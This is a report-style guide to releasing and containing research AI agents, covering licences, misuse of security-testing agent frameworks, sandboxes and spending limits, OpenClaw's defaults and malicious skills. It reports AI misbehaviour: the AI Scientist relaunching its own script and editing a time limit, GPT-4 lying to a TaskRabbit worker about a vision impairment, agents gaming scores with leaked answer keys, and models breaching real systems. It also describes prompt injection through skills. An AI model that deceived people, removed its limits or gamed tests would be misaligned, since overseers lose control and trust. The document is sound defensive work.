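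### Licences that restrict use

Some licences let anyone read, run and change the code but prohibit harmful uses, such as spreading malware or disinformation. Many are called Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted one, according to McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. Most of the research on these licences concerns models, but some versions cover code. The RAIL Initiative's *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses* include two for source code, one of which permits only research use. AAAI, a scientific society for AI, gives researchers whose papers it accepts the option of releasing code and models under such terms (*RAIL License*, 2023).

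Developers who publish code seem interested in licences that restrict how it is used. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, studied 308 licences that people had made with an online generator over 14 months. Nearly half covered source code, though people chose fewer restrictions for code than for models. These people had sought out a tool for writing restrictive licences, so the figure is weak evidence about developers in general. Among the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, 12.1% had a RAIL licence and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source one.

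A restriction works only if someone notices a violation and acts on it. McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". Software can detect that a program contains somebody's code, but it is much less able to show how the operator uses the program. They add that academics and small organisations may struggle to find out how others use their work.

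The restrictions also tend to disappear as people reuse the material. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, and found that in 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive terms and applied a permissive licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports a similar drift as people build new models from old ones, and suggests that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of legal action. Agent code could differ, but a small team has no obvious advantage over a large model developer in enforcing its terms.

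Copyright also protects the code, not the idea behind it. Many companies will still obey a licence to avoid a dispute, so *Open source maintainers need an answer to AI clean rooms* overstates the case when it argues that AI tools have made every software licence "effectively worthless" by letting anyone generate an equivalent program. But for an agent of about 100 lines, a stranger could write a replacement even without AI.

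Licence restrictions on use work best against people who fear being sued. They may keep a company from building a prohibited product, and they give the author grounds to ask a hosting site to remove a copy. A licence won't stop a criminal who is prepared to break into a hospital's network. But a broad ban on creating malware might deter some defenders by leaving them unsure whether they may write harmless samples for testing.

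These licences have little effect on reproducibility, since the code stays public, but research-only terms can exclude company researchers. They also conflict with the usual definition of open source, which lets people run software for any purpose, and may disqualify a project from the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. Even requiring users to label AI output is controversial. In March 2025, members of an open-source licence review list debated whether one such clause was compatible with the definition. Riehle (2025), in *Notice requirement for model output*, pointed out that researchers already have to declare their use of AI when they submit articles. For machine-written papers, a journal can enforce disclosure more easily than the software's developer, because it can reject or retract a paper.

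### Known misuse of published agents

In April 2023 an anonymous user told Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent framework, to destroy humanity, and called the result ChaosGPT. The agent searched the web for powerful weapons, failed to enlist another agent and posted threats on Twitter, but harmed nobody. The user needed only enough technical skill to install the framework and type a goal, but the models of the time could do little to achieve it. Auto-GPT's developers could not have prevented this by withholding a dangerous component, because the framework was a general-purpose tool.

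Later cases involve frameworks that let a language model operate security testers' tools. Companies pay these testers to attack their systems, and criminals follow many of the same steps without permission, so an author cannot easily remove the harmful uses and keep the legitimate ones. Security companies linked three such frameworks to criminals in 2025 and 2026: HexStrike AI (Check Point), Villager (Straiker), and CyberStrikeAI (Team Cymru).

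| Framework | What the researchers observed | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| HexStrike AI | Posts on criminal forums discussed using it against newly announced flaws in Citrix network equipment, and some offered vulnerable machines for sale | That attackers had used it successfully, and that it could cut the work from days to minutes |
| Villager | People downloaded it about 10,000 times in two months from a public Python package site | That criminals would adopt it, as they had adopted earlier testing tools |
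| CyberStrikeAI | It was running on a server involved in a campaign against Fortinet firewalls in early 2026 | That the attackers used it to find or attack their targets |

The evidence on HexStrike AI is weak because people on criminal forums exaggerate, especially when they have something to sell. Citrix also said attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws when it announced them, so those attacks did not depend on the framework. Villager's download count includes researchers, curious programmers and automated copying, and Straiker did not identify a victim.

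CyberStrikeAI has the closest connection to real harm. In February 2026, Amazon reported that the attackers in the Fortinet campaign had compromised more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. It judged that the attackers had limited technical skill. They got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords, and moved on when a target was well defended. They also used commercial AI services, so it is hard to say how much CyberStrikeAI added, and they might have managed a similar campaign without it.

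### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more

Supporters of openness argue that attackers can easily replace whatever a small team withholds. This is convincing for the basic agent loop, which anyone can copy from dozens of projects. Public code also lets any outsider find mistakes and report them to the maintainers, which is harder with closed software. Pirch and colleagues, for example, found that one of OpenClaw's security checks recognised a dangerous command written in one form but missed every other valid way of writing it. Attackers can find such mistakes too, but they would have a reason to keep looking even if the code were secret.

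Opponents reply that even if a competent programmer can rebuild an agent, people who cannot program may not be able to. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) observes that automated attack tools used to require expertise, access to source code and days of computing, whereas teams of agents can now start from a single instruction in plain language. But the survey bases this on the work by Fang and colleagues, so it adds no independent support. Their agent also depended on a description of the flaw, which shows that it was much better at using known weaknesses than at finding new ones, though those results date from 2024.

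Cost may matter as much as skill. Fang and colleagues estimated that their agent spent $8.80 for each successful attack, compared with $25 for a human expert. They warned that the comparison was rough, since it assumes an expert earns $50 an hour and needs half an hour for each flaw. But an attacker can run many copies of an agent at once, but not of an expert. The Fortinet campaign fits this pattern, because AI seems to have helped unskilled attackers reach more victims without making them better at breaking into well-defended networks.

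Model providers also have less control than they did in 2024. Only GPT-4 could run Fang and colleagues' attacks, so OpenAI could in principle watch for similar activity and close accounts. Pirch and colleagues chose a downloadable model for their main tests because it reasoned and used tools well, and it carried out most of the attacks without refusing. No provider can cut off someone who runs such a model on their own computer. This makes it more important to withhold a dangerous component that is hard to rebuild, but attackers also have a capable model to help them rebuild it.

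Neither supporters nor opponents of publishing agent code can show how attacks would have gone if a particular framework had stayed private. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* leaves open whether agents will help attackers or defenders more. The answer probably depends on what a team publishes. A general agent loop gives attackers almost nothing new, and tests for known weaknesses help maintainers more than they help criminals. But a finished package that takes a target's address and returns access to its network saves an unskilled attacker the most work, and other researchers can usually check the science without it.

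### Questions to ask before release

A team can go through these questions for each component separately, since one repository often contains both harmless and dangerous parts.

- Does the component work against a real product that has not been repaired, or that many operators have not updated? If so, the team should warn the developers and delay that component.
- Could someone who is unable to build the attack run it with one command? If so, the team could publish the general framework and leave out the ready-made attack.
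- How long would a competent stranger need to rebuild the missing part from the paper? If the answer is an afternoon, holding it back offers little protection. If the answer is months, the case for withholding is much stronger.
- Can other researchers test the main claim without the withheld part? If they cannot, the team should arrange confidential access for reviewers or publish a harmless version that shows the same effect.
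- Would the harm fall on people who never chose to use the software, such as peer reviewers or the owners of other computers? Warnings to operators won't protect them, so the team needs a safeguard that works even when an operator ignores the instructions.
- Who will answer requests for the withheld material in two years, and what would lead the team to release it? If nobody will be there to answer, the team should set a release date now or admit that it is withholding the material permanently.

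## Containing the agent during research

A team runs its agent many times before release, often overnight and while the code is still full of mistakes. The model may write a program that deletes the wrong folder or never stops, and the framework will run it. The team therefore sets limits outside the agent, so they apply whatever the model writes. Each kind of limit stops only some failures, so a team needs several.

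### The AI Scientist without a sandbox

Sakana AI's paper-writing system is the best-known example of an agent running with few limits. The 2024 paper *The AI Scientist* says the first version had "minimal direct sandboxing" and reports three incidents. In one run, the model added a command to the experiment script that made the script relaunch itself. Python processes multiplied out of control until someone intervened.

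In another run, the model changed the script to save a checkpoint, a copy of the neural network being trained, after every update. The files took up nearly a terabyte. Even a small network can use this much storage, since 8,000 checkpoints of 120 megabytes each would take up 960 gigabytes.

In the third kind of incident, when an experiment exceeded the researchers' time limit, the model sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. It also occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries, so it ran code that nobody on the team had chosen.

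At the launch, Sakana AI said the system had tried to improve its chance of success by "modifying and launching its own execution script." The paper said that bypassing the researchers' constraints had implications for AI safety. Programmers who read the released code objected that the behavior was ordinary, if clumsy, debugging. The model's task was to edit the experiment script, and its instructions said that "we will run" a certain command after each change. A model could easily misread that as a request to put the command in the script. The model's explanation was that the edit would start the next experiment automatically.

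The critics made a similar point about the time limit. In the released code, a separate program enforces the limit, and the model has no reason to edit that program. The published screenshot seemed to show a change to timing code inside the experiment script, probably in an earlier version. As far as anyone knows, the researchers had not told the model that the limit was a rule. The checkpoints wasted disk space and did not benefit the model.

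The critics are probably right that the model wasn't seeking computing power for its own purposes. The paper contains no evidence that it was, and there was no sandbox to escape from. But a full disk stops everyone's work whatever the cause, and a model can remove a limit by mistake as easily as on purpose if the limit is in a file it can edit.

The paper recommends running the system in a container, restricting its internet access and limiting its storage. It also reports a benefit of running the agent with few restrictions. The researchers had forgotten to create a results folder, and in every successful run the agent noticed the error and fixed it. A sandbox would still have allowed this fix if the agent could write to its own working folder.

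The 2026 *Nature* version by Lu and colleagues mentions neither the three incidents nor a sandbox in its main text. It gives time limits of 7,200 seconds per experiment for the original system and one hour per experiment for the newer one. The newer system runs the model's code in a Python interpreter as soon as the model has written it. It runs many experiments in parallel and takes from several hours to more than 15 to produce a paper. In its announcement of the article, Sakana AI lists weak ideas, coding difficulties and invented citations among the limitations, but not containment. The 2024 paper has more useful advice for groups that want to run the code safely.

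### Accounts, containers and virtual machines

The easiest protection to set up is a separate user account on the same computer. If file permissions are set correctly, the agent's programs cannot read the researcher's private keys or delete their thesis. A separate account does not restrict internet access. By itself, it would not have stopped any of the AI Scientist incidents, because programs in different accounts still share the machine's memory and disk.

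A container gives programs their own view of the file system and of the other programs running. Code inside it cannot reach the host computer's files unless the team attaches a folder, and the team can discard the whole container after each run. Code can read and change an attached folder just as it could without a container, so the team should attach only what the task needs and make it read-only where possible. By default, Docker lets containers reach the internet and sets no limit on memory or processor time. With these defaults, a script that keeps relaunching itself could crash the host computer.

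Docker can also weaken the protection that a separate account provides. In the setup instructions for *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the agent that rewrites its own code, the fix for a permission error is to add the user's account to the "docker" group. On a standard Linux installation, any program running under such an account can start a container with the host's entire disk attached, which amounts to administrator access. Code that the team mistakenly runs outside the agent's container gains this access, although code inside the container doesn't.

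All ordinary containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system that handles every request to open a file or use the network. A flaw in the kernel can let code break out of its container. gVisor, an open-source program from Google, reduces this risk by handling most of those requests itself instead of passing them to the machine's kernel. A small virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that runs the virtual machine.

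Both options slow the agent somewhat, and both can make it harder to use graphics cards, which most machine learning groups need. Neither limits the access that the team has granted, so an agent with a working password and an open internet connection can cause harm without escaping its sandbox. For a group whose agent edits only the group's own code, restricting the network will probably prevent more trouble than adding gVisor. Stronger isolation is worth the effort when the agent runs strangers' code, tests attacks or shares a machine with valuable data.

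### Network access and credentials

An allowlist names the addresses that a program may contact, and the network blocks the rest. It can stop an agent from sending files to a stranger's server, attacking someone else's computer or downloading a package from an unknown site. The 2024 paper on the original AI Scientist recommends allowing only Semantic Scholar, a search service for academic papers. The newer version is harder to restrict because it is instructed to find datasets on Hugging Face while it works. A team could download the likely datasets in advance and leave Hugging Face off the list.

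An agent can leak data through any permitted site that accepts uploads. For example, an agent allowed to fetch code from GitHub could publish a password there if it had an account. Sites where the agent can message people add another risk, because a container cannot limit what a person agrees to do for the agent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a safety test in which GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots by claiming to have a vision impairment. The model chose the lie itself, but the test is weak evidence of independent planning because the researchers running it had suggested hiring a worker and passed the messages along.

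The framework must still reach the model, which usually runs on a provider's server. The safest arrangement is to keep the agent loop outside the sandbox and send in only the commands that the model proposes. The sandbox then doesn't need the API key or an internet connection to reach the model.

If the agent does need a credential inside the sandbox, the team can issue one that expires within hours and gives access only to the service the task requires. A key that ends up in a published log will then have expired by the time a stranger finds it. The narrow permissions limit misuse while the key still works. The Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions take a more common and less careful approach, telling users to put their OpenAI and Anthropic keys in a file that the command line reads at start-up. This passes the keys to every program launched from there. Such keys normally work until someone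 cancels them.

### Hard limits on time, storage and money

A hard limit is one the agent cannot change. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that carry out studies with human participants. The coding agent can choose how long a program may run, up to a fixed ceiling, so slow statistical analyses can finish and the agent has a permitted way to ask for more time. The system also caps storage and installs software packages in virtual environments. These environments keep one project's packages from interfering with another's, but they don't restrict what a package's code can do, so they cannot replace a container.

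A time limit should end every process a program has started. If it ends only the first one, a script like the AI Scientist's can leave its copies running. Stopping the whole container solves this, and a cap on the number of processes stops the copying much earlier. A storage quota would have stopped the checkpoints after the first few gigabytes. None of these limits helps against quick damage, such as deleting a folder, which takes less than a second.

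*CodeScientist* (2025), another system that writes and runs its own experiments, limited each round of debugging to $1 of model calls and 90 minutes, with overall limits of $10 and six hours. The researchers made 250 attempts. If the $10 limit applied to each attempt, as seems likely, the model calls cost at most $2,500 in total.

Spending limits are best set in the provider's account, because a counter in the framework fails if the framework has a bug or the agent edits it. Some billing controls only send a warning email when spending reaches the limit, so a team should test the control by setting a very low limit and confirming that the provider refuses requests once spending reaches it.

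### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine makes containment harder because the agent edits the program that will run next. It archives every version that still works and picks the next agents to modify from that archive. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that every agent ran in an isolated sandbox with strict time limits and limited network access. The agents could change their own Python code but not the host computer. The researchers monitored the changes and found no harmful or malicious behaviour.

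Some of the rules were only instructions in the prompt, which told the model not to write infinite loops or install packages directly. If the model broke one of these rules, the time limit had to stop the loop or the network restrictions had to block the installation.

A sandbox also does not check whether an edit is good. If one agent introduces a security flaw that doesn't affect its test score, its descendants may inherit the flaw and carry it out of the sandbox when somebody copies the best agent for ordinary use. The archive therefore matters for safety as well as performance. It records which version came from which, so researchers can trace a bad change and return to an earlier version. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers also chose not to use the resulting agents in real software development.

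*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that can rewrite the procedure for deciding what to improve, which was fixed in the original system. These hyperagents can also rewrite their prompts, tools, memory and logging. In the main experiments, the researchers did not let hyperagents change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of rounds or the method of choosing which agents to modify. These restrictions were partly for safety and partly to stop agents from improving their scores by changing the test. In one preliminary experiment, the researchers also let the system change the selection method.

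The experiments ran in Docker containers with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and limits on time, memory and computing power. The team recorded and published the prompts, tool requests, code changes and failures. A hyperagent can edit its own logging, so the outer program's records are more trustworthy than the agent's.

HyperAgents starts a fresh container for each generation of agents and removes it afterwards. Its documentation describes the container as useful protection but "not a complete security boundary". Code inside can still cause harm within the container's permissions, for instance by making network requests or filling the disk. The documentation advises users to run the system on a separate machine without sensitive data, read each code change, start with five generations or fewer, and set memory and processor limits themselves. The paper, by contrast,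 describes enforced limits and no general network access, so a group that downloads the code should check which restrictions its copy actually has.

The setup could expose API keys because the software copies the whole repository into each container it builds. The documentation recommends keeping the keys in a file that Git ignores, which stops people from publishing them by accident. But Docker uses a separate list of files to leave out, and it copies the keys into the container unless that list includes the file.

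An agent can gain access to test answers without escaping its container. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that the code of two systems accidentally leaked answer keys. An agent with access to the answers could raise its score without getting better at the task, and this would not trigger any alarm about the host computer. Answers therefore belong with the evaluator, in files that the agent's container never receives.

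### Testing the sandbox before trusting it

Large laboratories also get their settings wrong. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had given supposedly simulated cybersecurity tests internet access, and its models had broken into real systems. A small team can look for such mistakes by running harmless code that attempts what the sandbox should prevent.

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 tests of this kind, written by hand in Python for Linux systems. Nineteen look for information, such as the computer's users or its environment variables, which are settings that a system passes to its programs and often include passwords. Another 17 try to read, change or take control of files. Eight try to communicate with the outside world, for example by email or by uploading to cloud storage, and seven attempt dangerous operations such as filling the disk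 or shutting down the machine.

The researchers ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in containers without administrator rights, uses gVisor, blocks almost all network traffic, limits resources and supplies data as read-only copies. All eight attempts at outside communication failed, and the researchers classed all seven dangerous operations as denied. The code could write only to a folder for temporary files and to one that mainly holds information about its own running processes.

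But the tests also found that the sandbox, though carefully built, unintentionally exposed environment variables containing keys and network addresses, which prompted the researchers to review whether the container needed them. On an ordinary research laptop, every attempt at outside communication succeeded, as did the attempt to force a shutdown. Rabin and colleagues say they have seen researchers run model-written code directly on personal laptops, although they offer this only as an anecdote.

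Some of the results on Dyff are weaker than they look. To avoid damage, the researchers checked whether the code had permission to change files instead of actually changing them, and used harmless substitutes for some dangerous operations. They also recorded a test as denied if it did not return the expected result, so a test that fails because of a missing library can look the same as one that the sandbox blocked. To tell them apart, a team can first run each test on a disposable machine without protection to confirm that it works.

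The suite does not try to exploit flaws in the kernel, and it has no test for a spending limit. A team can add a few tests of its own in an afternoon:

- start more processes than the cap allows;
- write a file larger than the quota;
- run a program past the time limit and check that its copies stop too;
- contact an address that is not on the allowlist;
- search the container for API keys and test answers.

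The team should repeat these tests whenever someone changes the setup, since a single attached folder or network setting can undo the protection.

### The worst case for one night

Before leaving an agent alone, a team can work out how much it could lose. Suppose a small group starts a queue of 56 tasks at 6 p.m. and returns at 8 a.m. The agent works on four tasks at a time and stops each task after 200 steps. Each step consists of one call to the model and one action, and takes 18 seconds. A task that reaches the step limit takes an hour, so the queue can last all 14 hours.

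Steps cost more as a task goes on because the prompt grows. If the provider charges $3 per million tokens (pieces of text a little shorter than a word) and the prompt grows steadily from 5,000 tokens to 95,000, the first step costs 1.5 cents, the last costs 28.5 cents, and the average is 15 cents. A group that estimated the bill from only the first ten steps would measure about 2 cents per step and expect roughly a seventh of the true cost. Charges for the model's replies would raise these figures, and discounts for repeated text would lower them.

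If every task reaches the step limit, the bill is the number of tasks times the steps per task times the average price of a step, or $1,680. The bill is much higher if a bug makes the agent start copies of itself that also call the model, because the step limit applies to each copy separately and no longer limits the total. The provider's limit on requests, assumed here to be 100 a minute, may be the next thing to slow the copies down.

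| Situation | Calculation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Every task reaches the step limit | 56 × 200 × $0.15 | $1,680 |
| Copies multiply up to the provider's request limit | 14 × 60 × 100 × $0.15 | $12,600 |
| Copies multiply, but the account has a hard $300 limit | Spending stops at the limit | $300 |
| Each task fills a 50 GB quota, and the group deletes its files afterwards | 4 × 50 GB | 200 GB |
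| Each task fills a 50 GB quota, and the group keeps its files | 56 × 50 GB | 2,800 GB |

These prices are assumptions, but the first total is realistic for academic work. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on its harder benchmark took roughly two weeks and cost about $22,000, or about $900 every 14 hours, without any malfunction.

The $300 limit need not interfere with a normal overnight run. If most tasks finish after 50 steps, while the prompt is still short, the whole queue costs about $135, less than half the limit. The limit still prevents most of the possible loss.

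Disk use needs a total limit as well as a limit for each task. If every task fills its quota and the group keeps all the files, a one-terabyte disk is full by 11 p.m. The remaining tasks then fail, and logging also stops if the logs are on the same disk. If the logs are on a separate disk that the agent cannot write to, the group can see the next morning which task caused the problem.

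## Choosing the settings and add-ons that users get

A lab can watch its own agent and rebuild the machine when something breaks. After release, the agent runs on computers the team will never see, which also hold the operator's real email, photographs and passwords. The team then influences how the agent runs mainly through defaults, the settings that apply unless the operator changes them.

Advice protects only operators who find, understand and follow it. OpenClaw, for example, publishes a "hardened baseline", a short configuration that an operator can paste in within a minute. It turns off shell commands and file tools, accepts connections only from the same computer and ignores unknown senders until the operator approves them. An operator who never sees the baseline gets only those of its settings that are already defaults.

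Operators are slow to act even on urgent advice. In early February 2026, the security company SecurityScorecard scanned the internet for OpenClaw installations that outsiders could reach. According to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, 78% of them still showed one of the project's two earlier names. The project had adopted its current name only ten days before, so operators had not neglected these copies for long, but the copies probably lacked several security fixes from January.

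Cloud customers often start from a ready-made template, so every copy begins with the default settings its author chose. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the exposed installations were concentrated at large hosting companies, which suggested that people were reusing the same insecure setup.

### What 157 projects provide

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects to see which protections their developers build in. Each project had at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026, connected to a language model and let the model act through at least one tool. Nearly half were coding or software engineering agents, and a fifth were personal assistants. Reviewers read the documentation, code, configuration and tests, and recorded how each agent could act, which controls applied, what the project tested,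 and how a model's decisions or a stranger's text might reach something sensitive.

| What the agent can reach | Projects | Share of those projects with each control |
|---|---|---|
| Commands on the computer | 148 | Approval 92.6%, sandboxing 69.6% |
| Files | 153 | Sandboxing 69.9%, rules on permitted actions 66.0% |
| Passwords and keys | 155 | Approval 91.6%, protected storage or removal from logs 63.9% |
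| Browser sessions | 119 | Approval 92.4%, limits on which sites it may use 73.1% |

Approval is probably more common than sandboxing because it is easier to build. An approval prompt takes a few lines of code, while a sandbox has to work on every operating system the project supports.

Testing is weaker. Of the projects, 87.3% had ordinary software tests and 60.5% had security tests, but only eight (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. The reviewers identified 45 projects in which untrusted text could influence a later action, and apparently all but one lacked such a test. Even the 5.1% may be too high, because one of the examples checks that the framework assembles a prompt in the right order and rejects malformed file names. That is useful, but it tests the surrounding code, not how a model responds to an attack.

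Dai and colleagues also found that 152 projects had several ways to perform similar actions. A framework might require approval for a command typed in the terminal, but run the same command without approval when it arrives through a web interface or in an automatic mode. In HexStrike AI, the security-testing framework that criminals discussed on their forums, a request could reach the computer's command line without a password, and the reviewers found no sandbox. They recommend attaching each control to the action it guards and writing a test that fails if somebody removes the control. A small team can do this with little work by sending every command through one function that applies the rules.

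The study records whether a control exists but does not establish that it works. The reviewers used AI tools to help find evidence and checked the results by hand, but they did not measure how often they agreed while developing their categories. The sample includes OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and other projects from large companies, and the 100-star minimum leaves out many student projects. The percentages may therefore overstate how common these controls are in small teams' projects. They also don't show how many projects switch their controls on by default.

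### OpenClaw's defaults

OpenClaw's approval system and sandbox would both count in a survey of features, but a new operator has to change the settings to get either one.

**Approval before commands.** As of November 2026, the defaults in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* let the agent run any command on the operator's computer without asking. OpenClaw calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The operator can instead block all commands, allow only listed ones, or have the agent ask before running any that aren't listed. When approvals are switched on, each one covers one exact command in one folder, and the command does not run if nobody is there to answer.

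The project seems to have loosened this default in early 2026. The February analysis of SecurityScorecard's report describes human confirmation as the default, whereas OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* from April calls running without approval "now the default". OpenClaw's trust page, which describes the project's security programme, gives the stricter default. An operator who relies on that page may connect a work account believing that the agent will ask for approval first. A team can avoid this problem by checking the documented defaults against the real ones in its release tests.

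OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* listed the sandbox as off by default in July 2026. OpenClaw's later announcement of version 2.0 mentions no change to this setting, so operators apparently still have to turn the sandbox on. When it is on, commands run in a container with no network access, read-only system files and a separate workspace, and OpenClaw refuses by default to attach folders that commonly hold keys.

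This strictness makes the sandbox harder to use. The operator needs Docker and has to build a container image, and a skill that downloads a package fails because the sandbox has no network access. An operator can also fill in all the container settings but leave the sandbox off. OpenClaw's security audit command detects this mistake, but a framework could block startup until the operator fixes it.

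**Network exposure.** OpenClaw's gateway, the program that connects the model to chat apps and tools, accepts connections only from the same computer on an ordinary installation. OpenClaw's *Security* says that the container images accept connections from elsewhere by default and tells operators to use authentication with them. The gateway requires a password or token by default. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the installer now stops if it would put OpenClaw on a network without authentication.

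**Who may message the agent.** By default, an OpenClaw agent on most chat services ignores a stranger's messages until the operator approves the sender. The stranger receives a code that expires after an hour, and each service can have only three requests waiting. Group chats also need the operator's permission. These defaults are sensible because most failures, in OpenClaw's words, amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

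However, everyone the operator approves can direct the agent to use the same tools. If a family shares an assistant, a teenager can ask it for anything a parent could. Under the basic default, all private chats also feed into one conversation, so details from one person's messages can appear in replies to another, although the command-line setup program separates the chats. When an approved person replies to a stranger's message, OpenClaw passes the quoted text to the model by default, so a stranger's text can reach the model without approval.

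**Storage of secrets.** OpenClaw keeps sign-in details and chat transcripts in files in the operator's home folder and recommends permissions that stop other users of the computer from reading them. When the sandbox is off, those permissions do not stop the agent, because its commands run under the operator's account. The installer in version 2.0 also looks for AI subscriptions and keys already on the computer, which saves typing but encourages people to reuse a key with no spending limit. A framework can at least keep the keys out of each command's environment variables, but protecting keys stored in files takes a sandbox or a separate user account.

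OpenClaw has much stricter controls on who can contact the agent than on what it can then do. Its own guidance is to assume the model can be manipulated and to limit the resulting damage. If approval and the sandbox are both off, a manipulated agent can do almost anything its operator could do at the keyboard.

### How many installations are exposed

Published counts of OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet range from about 18,000 to more than 220,000. The low figure comes from a February blog post, techscrapheart's *I Scanned Popular OpenClaw Skills* (2026), which does not identify who did the count. The high figure is in Intelligibberish's *OpenClaw's Security Nightmare* (2026), which gives no method. The best-known figure, 135,000, comes from SecurityScorecard's February count.

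Much of the difference between the counts comes from when they were taken. Censys, a company that scans the internet, saw the number of exposed OpenClaw deployments grow from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, according to Adversa AI. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* dates the higher count to 31 January. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the company found more than 40,000 in its first 24 hours of scanning, and that the total kept rising as more people installed the software.

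Researchers also count different things. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's early result as 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, so counting addresses gives a total about 29% lower than counting installations. SecurityScorecard recognised OpenClaw partly by the small icon its control page sends to browsers. Some other search tools miss most servers because they find only those that announce the software's name. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) warns that two methods used on the same day can differ by a factor of 1,000.

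Censys confirmed 63,070 live installations on 31 March. CyberDesserts compares this with the February figure and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks as operators updated and closed connections. Some operators surely did, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the two figures come from different companies' scanners.

An installation is "exposed" if a stranger's computer can reach it, even if it asks for a password. In May, ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw Security Crisis Deepens* (2026) reported 135,000 exposed installations and gave the same number for installations running without authentication. A count of reachable machines cannot show how many lack authentication. An agent that scanners cannot find may also be unsafe, because it still reads email and web pages written by strangers.

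The cause of the exposure is disputed too. SecurityScorecard said that OpenClaw accepts connections from any network "out of the box". According to the analysis of its report, this is true only of the supplied Docker configuration, and the ordinary installation accepts only local connections. The correction is fair, but the project also chose the default that Docker users get. Many of the exposed copies were old, and earlier versions may have been more permissive.

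Attackers look for such machines. CyberDesserts found 9,993 internet addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port on 31 March, and 3,282 of them had a record of malicious activity. Other software uses the same port, so not all of these probes were aimed at OpenClaw.

### How a skill gains the agent's authority

A skill is usually a folder containing a file of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Suppose an operator installs one advertised as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker. The model follows the skill's instructions to download and run a helper program, and the framework carries out the command under the operator's account. With approval off, nobody sees the command before it runs. An attacker can therefore run code this way without finding a flaw in OpenClaw or guessing a password.

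Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a skill's instructions carry the agent's full authority, so the skill's author can use accounts the agent is already signed in to. *ClawdPwned*, an academic study of OpenClaw skills, lists credit card numbers, LinkedIn logins and cryptocurrency wallets among the things a malicious skill could steal.

Some attacks target the operator instead of the model. In late January 2026, the company Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, and found 341 malicious ones. Intelligibberish describes skills with names such as "solana-wallet-tracker" that contained fake instructions to install another program first. An operator who follows such instructions by hand runs the program outside the agent's sandbox, so the sandbox offers no protection.

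OpenClaw also has plug-ins, which are code that runs inside the gateway. The sandbox covers the agent's tools but not the gateway, so turning on the sandbox doesn't contain a malicious plug-in. OpenClaw scans each plug-in for dangerous code before installing it and blocks the installation if it finds a critical problem. A skill can change after installation, and OpenClaw may load an edited instruction file on the agent's next turn, so an operator who has read the file can't assume that the agent is still following the same text.

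### Why estimates of malicious skills vary

CyberDesserts' *OpenClaw Security Risks* (2026) gives a higher total than Koi Security but a lower percentage, and other sources disagree with both.

| Reported by | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibberish | 341 of 2,857 skills, or 12% | Koi Security's audit of the registry in late January |
| Unit 42 | About 17% | The skills that Bitdefender analysed in the first few weeks |
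| CyberDesserts | 1,184 skills; separately, about one package in twelve | The registry as it grew past 13,700 skills |
| ClawSpiral | More than 820 skills, or about 20% | Confirmed malicious skills, as reported in May |
| CyberDesserts | 36% | Skills in which Snyk found a prompt injection risk |

Snyk's figure is the highest because it measures a weakness, which a skill can have even if its author meant no harm. For example, a skill that reads web pages without safeguards can expose its user to prompt injection.

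ClawSpiral's two numbers do not match the size of the registry. If 820 skills were 20% of the total, ClawHub would have had about 4,100, but CyberDesserts had already reported more than 13,700, which would make 820 about 6%. The percentage may come from an earlier count, or ClawSpiral may have combined figures from different studies.

Attackers can also upload many copies of one skill, so the share of bad skills is a poor measure of how many attackers there are. techscrapheart saw flagged skills return to ClawHub within days under new names, and found by hand some disguised ones that a scanner had missed. The re-uploads inflate a running total of bad skills, and the missed ones make it too low. None of these percentages shows how many people installed the bad skills. If 12% of a registry's skills were malicious, nearly all downloads could still go to a few safe ones, or a single popular fake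 could do most of the damage.

### What a small registry can afford to check

A small team can review every skill only if it keeps the collection small. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each skill, a collection of 50 would take little more than a working day. The 2,857 skills that Koi Security audited would take about 476 hours, or twelve working weeks. Reviewing 13,700 skills would take more than a year, and the reviewer would have to start again as authors published updates.

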